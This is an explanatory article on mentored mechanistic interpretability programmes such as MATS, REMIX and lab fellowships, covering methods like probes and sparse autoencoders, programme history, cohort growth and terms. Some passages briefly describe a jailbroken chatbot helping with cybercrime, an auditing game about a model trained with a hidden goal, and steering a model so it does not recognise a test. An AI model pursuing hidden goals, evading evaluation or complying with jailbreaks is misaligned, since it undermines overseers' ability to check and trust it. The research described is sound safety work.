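# Mentored research programmes for mechanistic interpretability outside large AI labs

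## What is a mentored interpretability programme?

In a mentored interpretability programme, a newcomer spends weeks or months on a research project about the inner workings of neural networks, supervised by an experienced researcher. The newcomer does not need a job at an AI company or a place on a doctoral course. The best documented example is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which covers several branches of AI safety, including interpretability.

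### A question about a model's internals

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network produces its behaviour, using the network's internals. The field exists because developers design the training process but do not directly design the capabilities that come out of it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that in almost all cases developers do not understand the resulting mechanisms. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has supervised many MATS scholars, told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that a network is a list of billions of numbers, the parameters, plus some very simple arithmetic. He said that a researcher can read all the numbers and all the intermediate working. Researchers still lack an account of what these numbers mean.

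Suppose a language model is given the string "ABABA" and predicts "B". A tester could try hundreds of similar strings and establish that the model reliably continues repeating patterns, without learning how it does so. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) use this case in *Mechanistic?* to show what an explanation of a model's internals looks like. Language models contain attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Some heads match the current "A" with an earlier "A", and others pick up the "B" that followed it. Researchers call this arrangement an induction head. It explains the prediction in terms of parts that a researcher can locate, disable and test.

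It is also an incomplete explanation. Some researchers want explanations to cover the whole causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that this would also require explaining how the model identifies "ABABA" as a repeating pattern and how attention to the earlier letters leads to a prediction of "B".

### What "mechanistic" requires

Researchers disagree about what counts as mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe identify four uses of the term. The narrow technical use requires a claim about causal mechanisms inside the network, while the broad technical use includes any research that describes a model's internals. The narrow cultural use covers work by a particular community that grew up around the term, whatever methods it uses, and the broad cultural use covers more or less all interpretability research. Saphra and Wiegreffe sort papers partly by how the lead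 authors entered the field, so a newcomer's route into the field can affect what others call their work.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), set out one of the stricter definitions of the field. An explanation must concern the network itself, not the system around it. It must refer to real entities within the model, trace a step-by-step causal chain rather than a correlation, and make falsifiable predictions. They intend this to exclude concept-based interpretability, in which a researcher starts from a human concept and looks for the parts of the network that correspond to it. Sharkey and colleagues instead include concept-based work as one of the field's two main approaches. The other is reverse engineering, in which the researcher breaks a network into parts, proposes a role for each and then tests the proposal.

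Nanda's working definition is looser than Ayonrinde and Jaburi's. In the 80,000 Hours interview he describes the field as using the internals of a model to understand it. This excludes work that only compares inputs with outputs, which isn't mechanistic, and work that only tries to make the model perform better, which isn't interpretability. In 2023 he asked for more, saying on the podcast AXRP that he held himself to an "extremely high standard" of understanding the algorithms a network runs. He compared the work to recovering a program's source code from its compiled form. By the 80,000 Hours interview he had concluded that full understanding of a model "hasn't really panned out", though he still thought partial understanding was useful for safety.

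This is one influential researcher's view, and other mentors hold different ones. But a broad reading seems more useful for describing the programmes, because the strict one would exclude much of what mentors in the field supervise.

### The basic methods

Most of the methods work on activations, the numbers a network computes at a given layer (one stage of its calculation) while it processes an input. Unlike parameters, which stay fixed once training ends, activations change with every prompt and describe the network's state at a particular moment.

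To read activations, a researcher needs the model itself. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, so outsiders can inspect and alter its internals. A public API is an interface that typically takes in text and returns text, so a researcher with only API access can study what a model does but not how it does it. Much research is possible with downloadable models; *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), for instance, uses public open-weight models and public collections of text for all its experiments.

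One example can illustrate the four techniques that a newcomer encounters first. A user asks a chatbot for help with a cybercrime, using a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round the model's refusals), and the chatbot complies. Did the model fail to detect that the request was harmful, or did it detect the harm and help anyway?

A linear probe tests whether a piece of information is present in a model's activations. To test for harmfulness, for example, a researcher collects activations from harmful and harmless prompts and trains a simple classifier to tell them apart. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he and his colleagues did this and found that a jailbroken model still represents the prompt as harmful, but that this no longer leads to a refusal. He was cautious about relying on such probes as a safeguard, because few people have yet had the chance to try to defeat them. A more basic limit,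 which Sharkey and colleagues stress, is that a probe detects a correlation, so a successful probe does not establish that the model uses the information.

Activation patching tests which activations cause a behaviour. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, such as a plain request that it refuses and a jailbroken version that it answers. They then copy activations from one place in the first run into the second and check whether the model refuses again. If it does, something at that place affects whether the model refuses. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) lists two common uses: locating where a model stores a fact and finding the attention heads responsible for a behaviour.

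A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations to change its output. This shows how the model behaves when its activations shift in that direction. A common method is to subtract the average activations on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones, then add the difference while the model responds to something new. Steering can test a hypothesis, but it is also useful to people who have no interest in explanation. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gives the example of steering a model so that it does not treat a situation as a test.

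All of these require the researcher to have some idea of what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is used when the researcher has no such idea and wants to find out what the activations contain. It is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each item will match a single concept that people can understand, which *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) describes as a hypothesis.

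Nanda's favourite evidence for SAEs is an "auditing game" run by Anthropic, in which researchers gave a model a hidden goal and several teams competed to find it. A team with an SAE won easily. But by Nanda's account, one member in New York had finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast began their day, and those colleagues then formed a separate team and did less well. That member may therefore have mattered as well as the SAE. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that SAE findings, like those from probes, still need causal checks, which take considerable resources.

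### Scholars, mentors and streams

A participant in a mentored programme is called a scholar, although MATS and several other programmes now say "fellow". The mentor is an experienced researcher who supervises the project, often alongside a full-time job elsewhere. MATS is organised into streams, each consisting of one mentor, or several with a shared research agenda, and the scholars who work with them. According to MATS, applicants apply to particular streams, so they settle much of their choice of subject before the programme starts.

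MATS also employs research managers who, according to its *Winter 2026* programme page, meet most scholars and mentors every week to help with research strategy, obstacles and coordination. Judging the research itself remains the mentor's job. Most scholars work on an independent project and settle its scope with their mentor in the early weeks. *Applying to MATS* lists two milestones. The first was a proposal or research plan in past cohorts, and the second is a poster at a symposium.

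Scholars in mentored programmes do not all consider mentorship the most valuable part. In the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, which covers a cohort of 63, 38% of scholars called it the most valuable element. This figure comes from the programme's own feedback and from a single cohort.

### Four kinds of scheme

People use "programme" for schemes that ask very different things of a participant.

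- Taught courses work through exercises with known answers. ARENA, whose coding tutorials many newcomers use, is the familiar example. Participants learn to run the methods above but need not produce new research.
- Part-time remote projects pair a participant with a mentor online, so that the participant can keep a job or stay on a degree. SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research) works this way.
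- Full-time residential programmes bring scholars together in one place, with a stipend, to do a research project. MATS belongs here, somewhat loosely: *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* describes twelve weeks in Berkeley, London or remotely, depending on the mentor.
- Lab fellowships are schemes that an AI company runs for people it does not employ. The Anthropic Fellows Program is one, and University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* listing describes four months of full-time research with direct mentorship from Anthropic researchers, aimed at a public output such as a paper.

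These categories overlap. MATS's *Autumn 2026* page includes a stream in which all the mentors come from Anthropic, share a single application and often supervise projects together. To a scholar, that may seem much like a lab fellowship, though MATS runs the surrounding programme. The distinctions still matter when interpreting any statistic about results, because the number of papers from people who worked full-time for months is a poor guide to what someone will get from a taught course or an evening project.

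### What "outside large labs" means

"Outside large AI labs" describes the scholar's position. A scholar has no job at a large AI company and normally no access to its private models, but the mentor may well have both. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among its mentors' employers, along with non-profits such as Redwood and METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

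Even a lab's own fellowship can leave its fellows outside the lab in this sense. In a call for applications due in January 2026, Anthropic told candidates that they would "primarily use external infrastructure", such as open-source models and public APIs. The wording allows exceptions, but fellows usually work with the lab's researchers without internal access to its models.

So these programmes are separate from the large labs in the materials they use, but much less so in their ideas. In the Anthropic stream at MATS, scholars hear project pitches and may also pitch their own, which gives the lab's staff considerable say in which questions get asked. But when a scholar works on an open-weight model, any other researcher can download the same model and repeat the experiment, which is often not possible with research on a company's private systems.

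### Compared with a PhD or studying alone

Somebody who wants to do this research could apply for a PhD instead, or download a model and start tonight.

Gleave, Ortega and McGowan argue in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* that a doctorate is a good way to train research leads, people who can come up with research directions and tell the good ones from the bad. They think this training typically takes around five years. Much of their argument is about feedback. Testing an idea can easily take six months, but an experienced supervisor can often judge within a meeting whether it is promising, so a student with a good supervisor gets feedback on far more ideas than they could test. A PhD also brings three to five years of more or less assured funding and, under a hands-off supervisor, the freedom to work on almost anything.

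They concede that the quality of supervision varies widely, that many students suffer from poor mental health, and that a department with no interest in AI safety will not teach anyone to judge whether a result matters for the field. (The essay mainly gives the opinion of Gleave, who did a PhD at Berkeley and reports having had a great time.) *Why you shouldn't do a PhD*, by someone who started one and left, adds that the author regularly dropped ideas for experiments for lack of computing power. MATS, by comparison, gives its scholars a compute budget.

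A mentored programme provides the same sort of frequent feedback for a much shorter time. If Gleave and colleagues are right about the five years, twelve weeks will not turn a beginner into a research lead. It may be enough for a scholar to complete one project and find out whether the work suits them, and one who finds that it doesn't has lost only a summer. Gleave and colleagues compare the PhD with independent research and with jobs carrying out other people's ideas, and say they would be excited to see better alternatives, so their essay is not an argument against mentored programmes.

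Self-study is cheaper still and has no admissions process. In *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*, Nanda and Smith write that people wildly overestimate what they need to know. They list linear algebra, some probability and calculus, Python, a common machine-learning library and a thorough grasp of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Their test for understanding the transformer is whether the learner can write a working copy of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

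People who study alone have no one to tell them when a result is wrong. Gleave and colleagues consider an hour of mentoring every other week the minimum for most people, and they think working alone also hurts motivation. But they make a partial exception for mechanistic interpretability, where experiments run quickly and the lack of a mentor "may be only a modest cost". This is probably the best argument that a programme is unnecessary.

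This holds only if quick results are also informative, and the history of probing gives some reason to doubt that they are. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that, without proper experimental design, many early probing methods seemed to extract more information from random representations than from those of trained models. A beginner working alone could get an impressive number from such a probe in an afternoon and not realise anything was wrong. A mentor who knows that literature would ask at the next meeting how the probe performs on random representations.

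## How did this route into the field develop?

When the first mentored programmes opened, newcomers had few people to ask for regular advice on interpretability. University researchers had studied the internals of language models for years, but the work called mechanistic interpretability came from a handful of groups. The best known was Chris Olah's team at Anthropic, which in December 2021 published a detailed account of how small transformers work. Redwood Research was building another group.

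Teaching material was also limited. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a 2024 review of the field, described the most accessible introductions as scattered across blogs and lists. The six it cites have only three lead authors, Olah, Neel Nanda and Lee Sharkey. This is a rough measure, since the citations were meant as reading for beginners and not as a count of researchers. Still, newcomers were learning the field from very few people, and both Nanda and Sharkey went on to mentor at MATS.

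### MATS began with theory

MATS began as a programme in alignment theory rather than interpretability. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) ran a trial of it in late 2021 under the name ML Alignment Theory Scholars. The organisers used "alignment theory" to mean working out from first principles, rather than by experiment, how to make AI systems do what people intend. Most of the interpretability research in later cohorts is experimental.

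The organisers asked the tutors of a reading course on AI safety to suggest promising participants, then interviewed them. Those who got in were paid to spend ten hours a week for six weeks on a reading list from Evan Hubinger, the only mentor. Each also chose a research post from Hubinger's selection and wrote a clearer, expanded version. Hubinger used these pieces to decide who would go on to two months of original research. The organisers expected ten to fifteen posts, one from each participant, so the group was probably about that size.

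Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, recommended three grants totalling $195,000 to support the programme. In the trial, participants first trained and produced a test piece, and the mentor then decided who would get research places. Nanda later used the same approach in his own stream.

A second round ran in the summer of 2022. *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (Kidd, Warlop and Oliver Z, 2022), the call for applications, went up on 27 April and listed six mentors, including Hubinger but not Nanda. MATS's *Summer 2022* page calls this its first full-scale programme, with 31 scholars and seven mentors. The scholars spent five weeks online and eight in Berkeley. Their mentors came from a wider range of organisations than before, including OpenAI and EleutherAI, a group known for releasing open-weight models.

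### The winter of 2022-23

Interpretability got its own places in October 2022, when two organisations advertised for the same winter.

On 8 October Kidd, Warlop and Smith (2022), in *SERI MATS Program*, invited applications for the next MATS cohort. Their call listed 17 mentors, this time including Nanda. On 27 October Nadeau, Xander123 and colleagues (2022), in *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)*, advertised a programme devoted entirely to interpretability. According to Redwood Research, REMIX lasted a month and first ran that winter.

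Redwood's staff had explained some behaviours of GPT-2 small and of toy models, and they designed REMIX so that a larger group could produce many more such explanations in parallel. Redwood's staff directed the research by default, so participants did not need to bring a research plan. Participants would all check their explanations with the same method, which Redwood called causal scrubbing.

Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about which parts of a network produce a behaviour and what information each part uses. In the "ABABA" example, a researcher might propose that the prediction of "B" depends on one attention head, and that this head uses only the letter that followed an earlier "A". If so, nothing else about the text should matter to the head. The researcher therefore replaces the activations that supposedly don't matter with activations from other texts, and measures how well the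 model still predicts. If its performance falls sharply, the hypothesis has left out something important. The method is close to activation patching, but it tests a whole explanation at once rather than a single location.

REMIX therefore had one method and one organisation's agenda, while MATS let each mentor set the direction. The case for REMIX depends on whether explanations are still reliable when many people produce them quickly, and a later MATS project gives some reason to worry. Niels uit de Bos, a scholar in the winter 2023-24 cohort, worked with Adrià Garriga-Alonso to test three published circuits, which are explanations that pick out the parts of a network responsible for a task. They searched for the inputs on which each circuit differed most from the full model. Two of the three circuits failed on ordinary examples of the task they were meant to explain, a result MATS lists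 among that cohort's research. One of those two came from Redwood's work on GPT-2 small. Anyone who wants many explanations produced in parallel also needs people to look for cases where they fail.

The MATS cohort had grown to 58 scholars with 17 mentors, according to the programme's *Winter 2023* page. Some of the interest in interpretability came from the scholars, who ran their own study groups on it and on linear algebra.

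In Nanda's first stream, the scholar Wes Gurnee worked with Nanda and others on a paper that gives a good idea of what an outsider could do at the time. They used linear probes limited to a few neurons to look for more than 100 features in seven models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. If a probe limited to one neuron succeeds, that neuron carries information about the feature. In the early layers many features shared combinations of neurons, while the middle layers seemed to have some neurons dedicated to a single concept. MATS also lists work by scholars with Alexander Turner. They found eleven channels in a maze-solving network that tracked where the goal was, and could partly redirect the network by changing them. Another of Turner's projects made steering vectors from pairs of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate".

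### A first project without a mentor

Nanda also produced resources for people he did not supervise. In their guide to prerequisites, he and Smith explained how little beginners needed to know. He created TransformerLens, a free software library for loading a public language model and reading or changing its activations in a few lines of code. At the end of December 2022, he began to publish *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a series of posts that sorts research questions by area and difficulty, with suggestions for where to start on each.

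People who finish a tutorial have reproduced a known answer but still don't know what to work on, and suggesting a question is one of the main things a supervisor would normally do. The problem list gave them questions they could try on a small public model.

Nanda also asked applicants for such attempts. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reproduces his selection task for that cohort, in which applicants had to spend about ten hours on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability and show him how far they got. With a free library and a public list of problems, a person could prepare for this without knowing anyone in the field. The form on which the programme's scholars rated their technical skill also suggested that interpretability researchers consider how well they could use TransformerLens.

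There is a fairly clear path from free material to a first project and then to an application, but it is harder to say how much of the growth this path explains. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a few weeks before the problem list, and interest in AI safety would probably have risen without any tutorials. The materials better explain why newcomers chose interpretability in particular, since few other branches of AI safety offered beginners a small, well-defined experiment to run at home.

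### From scholar to mentor

More applicants are of little use to a programme without more mentors, and some of the new mentors were former scholars.

Jesse Hoogland was a scholar in the winter 2022-23 cohort. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, he later helped organise two conferences that led to a research agenda called developmental interpretability. Researchers in this area study how structure forms inside a network during training, whereas most mechanistic work analyses a trained model. They draw on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning in models where many different parameter settings give the same behaviour. Hoogland founded Timaeus, an organisation devoted to this agenda, and returned to MATS in winter 2023-24 as one of 16 new mentors.

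Besides what a mentor had taught him, Hoogland brought back a research direction that had barely existed when he applied, and new scholars could now choose to work with him.

Marius Hobbhahn was in the same cohort as Hoogland, with Hubinger as his mentor, and published several pieces on mechanistic interpretability. He then founded Apollo Research, which he told MATS "almost certainly would not have happened" without the programme. He explained that founders need to know and trust each other, and that at MATS he and his future colleagues could watch one another's research without commitment. He soon began publishing with later scholars. He co-wrote a paper with Cindy Wu, a scholar from winter 2023-24, on how redundant parameters hinder reverse engineering. MATS lists another paper he wrote with three scholars from summer 2024, on estimating what AI agents can do. That summer's cohort came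 less than three years after Hubinger's trial.

The accounts of Hoogland and Hobbhahn come largely from pages that MATS uses to attract applicants, which feature people who did well. The accounts show that a scholar could become a mentor or an employer within a year or two, but not how often this happens. Alumni can also help the next group of beginners without supervising anyone. For example, a scholar from the summer 2024 cohort co-founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools.

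### Too much interpretability?

By early 2024 the organisers of MATS thought interpretability had grown too large within the programme.

Mechanistic interpretability grew quickly at MATS. According to the *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, it made up a fifth of final projects, while evaluations and demonstrations, in which researchers test or display what models can do, made up a third. The following winter, 37% of scholars' talks featured mechanistic interpretability and 52% featured interpretability more broadly. Interpretability took up the whole first day of the two-day closing symposium. In comments on the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, the organisers put interpretability at 44% of all scholar research. The size of the jump is uncertain because these percentages count different things, but interpretability had clearly overtaken evaluations.

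MATS picks mentors first and then lets them choose scholars, so its decisions about a few popular mentors do much to determine what a cohort of about 60 studies. One mentor said in the comments that he had taken ten of the 63 scholars that winter, or 16%.

The MATS organisers announced that they would reduce the share of mechanistic interpretability and expand evaluations, scalable oversight and control. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on work that people cannot easily check. Control research aims to prevent harm from a model even if it is working against its users. One reason for the change was that nobody knows which line of research will succeed, so a programme should back several. The organisers also worried that favouring one style of research could shift the whole field towards it without anyone having decided that this was a good idea. MATS took about 60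 scholars at a time, and they estimated that only about 500 people worked on technical AI safety in total.

This seems to be the best reason for the change, because it holds even if interpretability is as valuable as its supporters think.

MATS planned a smaller change than its announcement might suggest. For summer 2024, the organisers intended to reduce interpretability from 44% to 35% of scholar research and increase oversight and control together from 17% to 27%. They had also said they wanted more work on evaluations and demonstrations, but planned for its share to go from 18% to 17%. Because the cohort was growing, MATS would probably still train more interpretability researchers than ever, with roughly 31 of about 90 scholars working on it, compared with about 28 the winter before.

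The first disagreement in the comments on the retrospective was about where scholars should work. A survey had found that they were most interested in Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but a commenter who works in AI policy thought many of them would do more good in government institutes, at independent evaluators or in new organisations. Nanda replied that, as a DeepMind employee, he was "obviously pretty biased", but that 44% of the scholars had worked on interpretability and the labs had some of the best teams for it, with Apollo and various academic groups as the main alternatives. He added that some alignment research needs direct access to the most advanced models, and that labs are good places for early-career researchers to improve as engineers. He was sceptical of inexperienced people founding organisations.

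This explains why interpretability scholars would want to join a lab, but not how many such scholars there are. The commenter answered that MATS strongly influences what scholars are interested in because it chooses both the mentors and the scholars, and that its choices gave too much weight to interpretability and too little to governance.

The organisers replied to such criticism that they had tried to broaden the programme but could not find enough mentors. They had approached 25 researchers in governance, policy and national security, received seven new expressions of interest and confirmed four governance mentors for the summer. They also cited demand, since interpretability was the most popular subject among both the 1,331 applicants and the 54 potential mentors whose interests they had data on.

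The applicant figures address part of the criticism, because applicants stated their interests before MATS selected among them. But they had chosen to apply to a programme with well-known interpretability mentors, probably after reading those mentors' tutorials. MATS and its mentors had therefore partly created the demand for interpretability, so it is weak evidence of how many interpretability researchers the field needs.

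For winter 2024-25, MATS had many more offers of mentorship than it could use. *MATS mentor selection* reports that 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 scholars, when the programme expected to have 80. MATS wanted to base its choice on how experts with a range of views judged the quality of different research directions. A year earlier it had struggled to recruit governance mentors, but with this many candidates it had much more control over the balance between subjects.

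### Growth up to 2026

MATS became an independent non-profit in 2024 and kept expanding. MATS (2025) reported 80 to 90 scholars in each of its two most recent programmes. The summer 2025 programme had 98 scholars and 57 mentors chosen from 115 applicants (MATS, *Summer 2025*). MATS announced the summer 2026 programme, its largest so far, with 120 scholars and 100 mentors.

| MATS cohort | Scholars | Mentors | Scholars per mentor |
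|---|---|---|---|
| Trial, late 2021 | about 10–15 (estimate) | 1 | about 10–15 |
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Winter 2022-23 | 58 | 17 | 3.4 |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Winter 2023-24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Summer 2024 | about 90 | 40 | 2.3 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

(For winter 2023-24 the retrospective gives 20 mentors in its summary but 23 where it discusses them individually.)

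Between the summers of 2022 and 2026, the number of scholars at MATS rose almost fourfold and the number of mentors about fourteenfold. In its first three years, to late 2024, MATS supported 344 scholars with 69 mentors in total, fewer mentors than it had in the summer of 2026 alone.

The ratio suggests that MATS no longer depends on a few people as it did when Hubinger read every test piece himself. Scholars do not necessarily have a mentor each, since many mentors supervise jointly, and a project may have one main mentor and several others who attend meetings and comment. Some mentors also supervise far more scholars than average. By 2026, Nanda had worked with about 60 MATS scholars, as many as the entire summer 2023 cohort, and favoured a more pragmatic kind of interpretability than in his first stream.

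### The labs start their own

Staff from large AI labs mentored in these programmes well before the labs ran any of their own. OpenAI staff were among the mentors at MATS in summer 2022, and Anthropic staff were among them the following winter. In December 2024, Anthropic announced the Anthropic Fellows Program, in which it recruits and pays the fellows itself.

The older arrangement has continued alongside it. At MATS in summer 2026, Anthropic ran the pitch session for a large joint stream, and dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and other organisations offered projects. Scholars had about a week to try projects before stating their preferences, and from the second week the person who had pitched a project became its main mentor. The mentors told applicants that people from the stream often moved into long-term jobs at places such as Anthropic, Redwood and OpenAI.

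Lab-run fellowships give newcomers another place to apply, but they may add less mentoring than they appear to, because a lab researcher who supervises a fellow in-house has less time for a MATS scholar.

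## How do the programmes differ, and what limits their size?

In 2026 newcomers could choose from at least nine schemes, including fellowships at Anthropic and OpenAI. The time commitment varies widely. A MATS scholar works 40 hours a week for 12 weeks, or 480 hours in all, while a SPAR participant can work as little as five hours a week for three months, or about 65 hours.

### What each programme offers

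LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research Labs) puts participants into small teams that each write a paper. Pivotal runs a nine-week fellowship, also in London. AI Safety Camp is online, and its participants join teams working on projects that the organisers have already approved. The PIBBSS Fellowship pairs researchers from fields such as neuroscience, physics and economics with mentors in AI safety. The organisation that runs it has renamed itself Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, but kept the old name for the fellowship.

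Programmes change their terms from one round to the next, so each row of the table is dated. The PIBBSS terms come from *PIBBSS Fellowship 2026-2027 ($3,000 stipend)* (Ogar, 2026), a notice on a site that lists opportunities. Anthropic's terms come from Business Today, and OpenAI's from Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*. A dash marks a missing figure.

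| Programme and round | Length | Hours a week | Place | Pay | Compute | Team size | Mentor time | Expected output | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | 40 | Berkeley or London | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | up to $16,000 a month (technical) or $8,000 (other) | usually 1 | at least 1 hour a week | research plan and symposium presentation | yes |
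| LASR Labs, winter 2027 | 13 weeks | full time | London | £15,000, plus food and flights | – | 3–4 | – | a submitted paper | yes |
| Pivotal, summer 2026 | 9 weeks | full time | London | £6,000 or £8,000, plus travel, weekday meals and housing help | included | usually 1 | weekly one-to-one | paper or policy brief | depends on mentor |
| PIBBSS, winter 2026-27 (Ogar) | 3 months | full time | Cape Town | $3,000 a month, plus room, workday meals and flight | – | usually 1 | – | symposium presentation | depends on mentor |
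| SPAR, spring 2026 | 3 months | 5–20 | remote | none (2025) | – | about 4 (autumn 2025 average) | 2–10 hours a week from each mentor | Demo Day | depends on project |
| AI Safety Camp, January–April 2026 | 3 months | 10 | online | – | – | usually 3–5 | weekly team meeting | depends on project | depends on project |
| ARENA 9.0, October–November 2026 | 4–5 weeks | full time | London | none, but housing, food and travel covered | – | pairs for exercises | teaching assistants | one-week final project | yes, as a taught week |
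| Anthropic Fellows, from late September 2026 (Business Today) | 4 months | full time | Berkeley or London | $3,850, £2,310 or CAD 4,300 a week | about $15,000 a month | – | – | publishable research or a technical output | yes |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship, September 2026–February 2027 (Help Net Security) | nearly 5 months | – | Berkeley or remote | monthly stipend | API credits and compute support | – | – | paper, benchmark or dataset | not a listed priority |

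Pay is easiest to compare in London, where three of the programmes pay in pounds. A Pivotal fellow on the lower rate gets about £670 a week, a LASR participant about £1,150 and an Anthropic fellow £2,310. Pivotal also gives £2,000 towards housing to fellows who don't already live in London, which narrows the gap with LASR for them. MATS pays less than half of Anthropic's weekly US rate but also provides housing, which is expensive in Berkeley.

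ARENA and SPAR do not pay participants, for different reasons. ARENA's participants are students on a short course, and it covers their travel, visas, accommodation and meals so that money doesn't keep anyone away. In 2025 SPAR told applicants that it did not pay participants but was looking into ways to fund them. Its participants work part-time from home, so they can keep a salary or a student grant.

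### How MATS organises its weeks

MATS publishes a lot about how it runs, so it is the easiest programme to describe in detail. Its rounds vary somewhat in length. The autumn 2026 round lasts ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December, and the winter 2027 round runs from 19 January to 10 April. A 40-hour week is close to a firm requirement, but MATS may accept 20 hours from exceptionally strong candidates with other serious responsibilities, unless they need a J-1 visa to work in the United States.

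Each scholar can expect at least one hour of a forty-hour week with their mentor, plus messages between meetings, but arrangements vary. Arthur Conmy, whose stream tests whether interpretability methods work on real safety problems, uses the scheduled hour for a group meeting and arranges extra conversations to see how scholars are doing. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on a mathematical approach to explaining how neural networks behave, gives each scholar at least an hour and often two or three. ARC's scholars work in its offices and spend about a quarter of their time collaborating or learning about other people's research.

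Research managers support scholars outside the weekly hour with a mentor. They follow each scholar's progress and help with grant applications and deadlines, which leaves the mentor's hour free for research. If a scholar spends that hour on a grant application, nobody experienced reviews that week's experiments. Pivotal also gives each fellow a weekly session with a research manager, who helps with career planning as well as the project.

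Research managers also see how well mentors are doing, and a scholar can tell them if a mentor is inattentive. When a mentor returns for another round, MATS uses ratings from research managers and scholars to help decide how many scholars the mentor should have.

Scholars have traditionally submitted their research plan in week six of the 12-week programme. That seems late for a 12-week project, but it makes more sense for scholars who intend to continue the project afterwards, and most scholars do continue.

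The extension phase begins about two weeks after the main programme and lasts six to twelve months. Scholars apply for it and can work from Berkeley, London or elsewhere. Under its winter 2027 terms, MATS offers $7,680 a month, a fifth more than in the main programme, with continued mentorship and compute. MATS reports that more than 80% of scholars who apply get an extension. For summer 2026, it said that about 75% of all scholars continue. If both figures hold for the same cohorts, about nine in ten scholars apply.

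MATS guarantees scholars 12 weeks, but most stay longer. A six-month extension is more than twice as long as the main programme, so a paper credited to MATS may have taken nine months to write. Pivotal extends strong projects by up to six months and reports that it accepted about 90% of extension applications in its previous cohort.

MATS has also greatly increased its compute budget. Scholars in the summer 2026 programme received a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 compute budget for the whole programme. For winter 2027, the stipend rises modestly to about $17,000 over the 12 weeks, while scholars on technical tracks can use up to about $43,000 of compute. Interpretability scholars who want to read the activations of a large open-weight model have to rent the hardware to run it, so the new limit lets them study larger models or run many more experiments.

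### Working alone or in a team

Most MATS scholars have their own project. At LASR Labs, three or four people work full-time on one paper for 12 weeks, after a week learning about the available projects. Each paper therefore gets 36 to 48 person-weeks of work, compared with 12 for a MATS scholar working alone without an extension. LASR says that applicants should consider the programme partly because a team can be more rigorous.

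Interpretability could benefit from teamwork more than most subjects. In a team, one person can look for inputs on which a circuit fails, as Niels uit de Bos did with published circuits, while another is still building the explanation. A scholar working alone has to do both, and is probably less motivated to look for failures that might ruin the paper.

Teams also let a mentor advise four people in one meeting. But each person gets less individual attention, and an employer will find it harder to tell who did what. A team must also agree on one question, so some members will work on something that wasn't their first choice. LASR asks participants for their preferences before forming teams, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

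The two designs differ less in practice. In Anthropic's stream at MATS, scholars on some projects meet every day without their mentors, and the most involved co-mentors do as much as the main mentor.

LASR builds its whole programme around a submitted paper, so its participants are likely to leave with finished work. That requirement may also discourage them from pursuing questions that could yield nothing after three months. Pivotal's requirement is looser, and blog posts and other formats are also common. A scholar who finds in week eight that a promising method doesn't work could write that up for Pivotal fairly easily, but might struggle to turn it into a conference paper.

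### Remote and residential programmes

MATS strongly encourages scholars to attend in person because it considers everyday contact with other researchers a core part of the programme. In London, ARENA, LASR and Pivotal share a building, the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), with Apollo Research and a number of independent researchers. A LASR participant with a question about linear probes may therefore find someone nearby who recently taught them at ARENA.

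A residential programme needs a desk and often housing for each scholar, and scholars have to relocate for a few months, sometimes on a visa. For this reason, MATS allows some remote participation if the mentor agrees, particularly for people with family obligations.

Remote programmes can reach many more people. Kairos, the organisation that runs SPAR, reports that its autumn 2025 round had 309 participants in 55 countries, working on 80 projects. SPAR then offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026, which it described as an increase of about 50%. A single SPAR round has far more participants than any MATS cohort.

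SPAR does not necessarily produce more research than MATS. At ten hours a week each, which AI Safety Camp expects of everyone, a team of four works about 520 hours over three months, slightly more than one MATS scholar in the main programme. The team will probably still get less done, because its members have to keep each other informed and fit the project around a job or degree, while the scholar works on it full time.

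A part-time programme still takes less commitment for someone who isn't sure about the work. An engineer can join SPAR for five hours a week without resigning and find out whether they enjoy studying activations, whereas MATS would require them to take three months off.

### Who chooses the question

Programmes also differ in how much of the research a scholar chooses. In a MATS stream on defensive cybersecurity, the mentors assign the direction and the scholar decides how to pursue it. In a stream on AI control, the mentor proposes several projects by default, but scholars can suggest their own. At ARC, the mentor and scholar discuss possible projects and choose one that fits ARC's research goals and the scholar's preferences. Most ARC scholars work on several projects during their stay.

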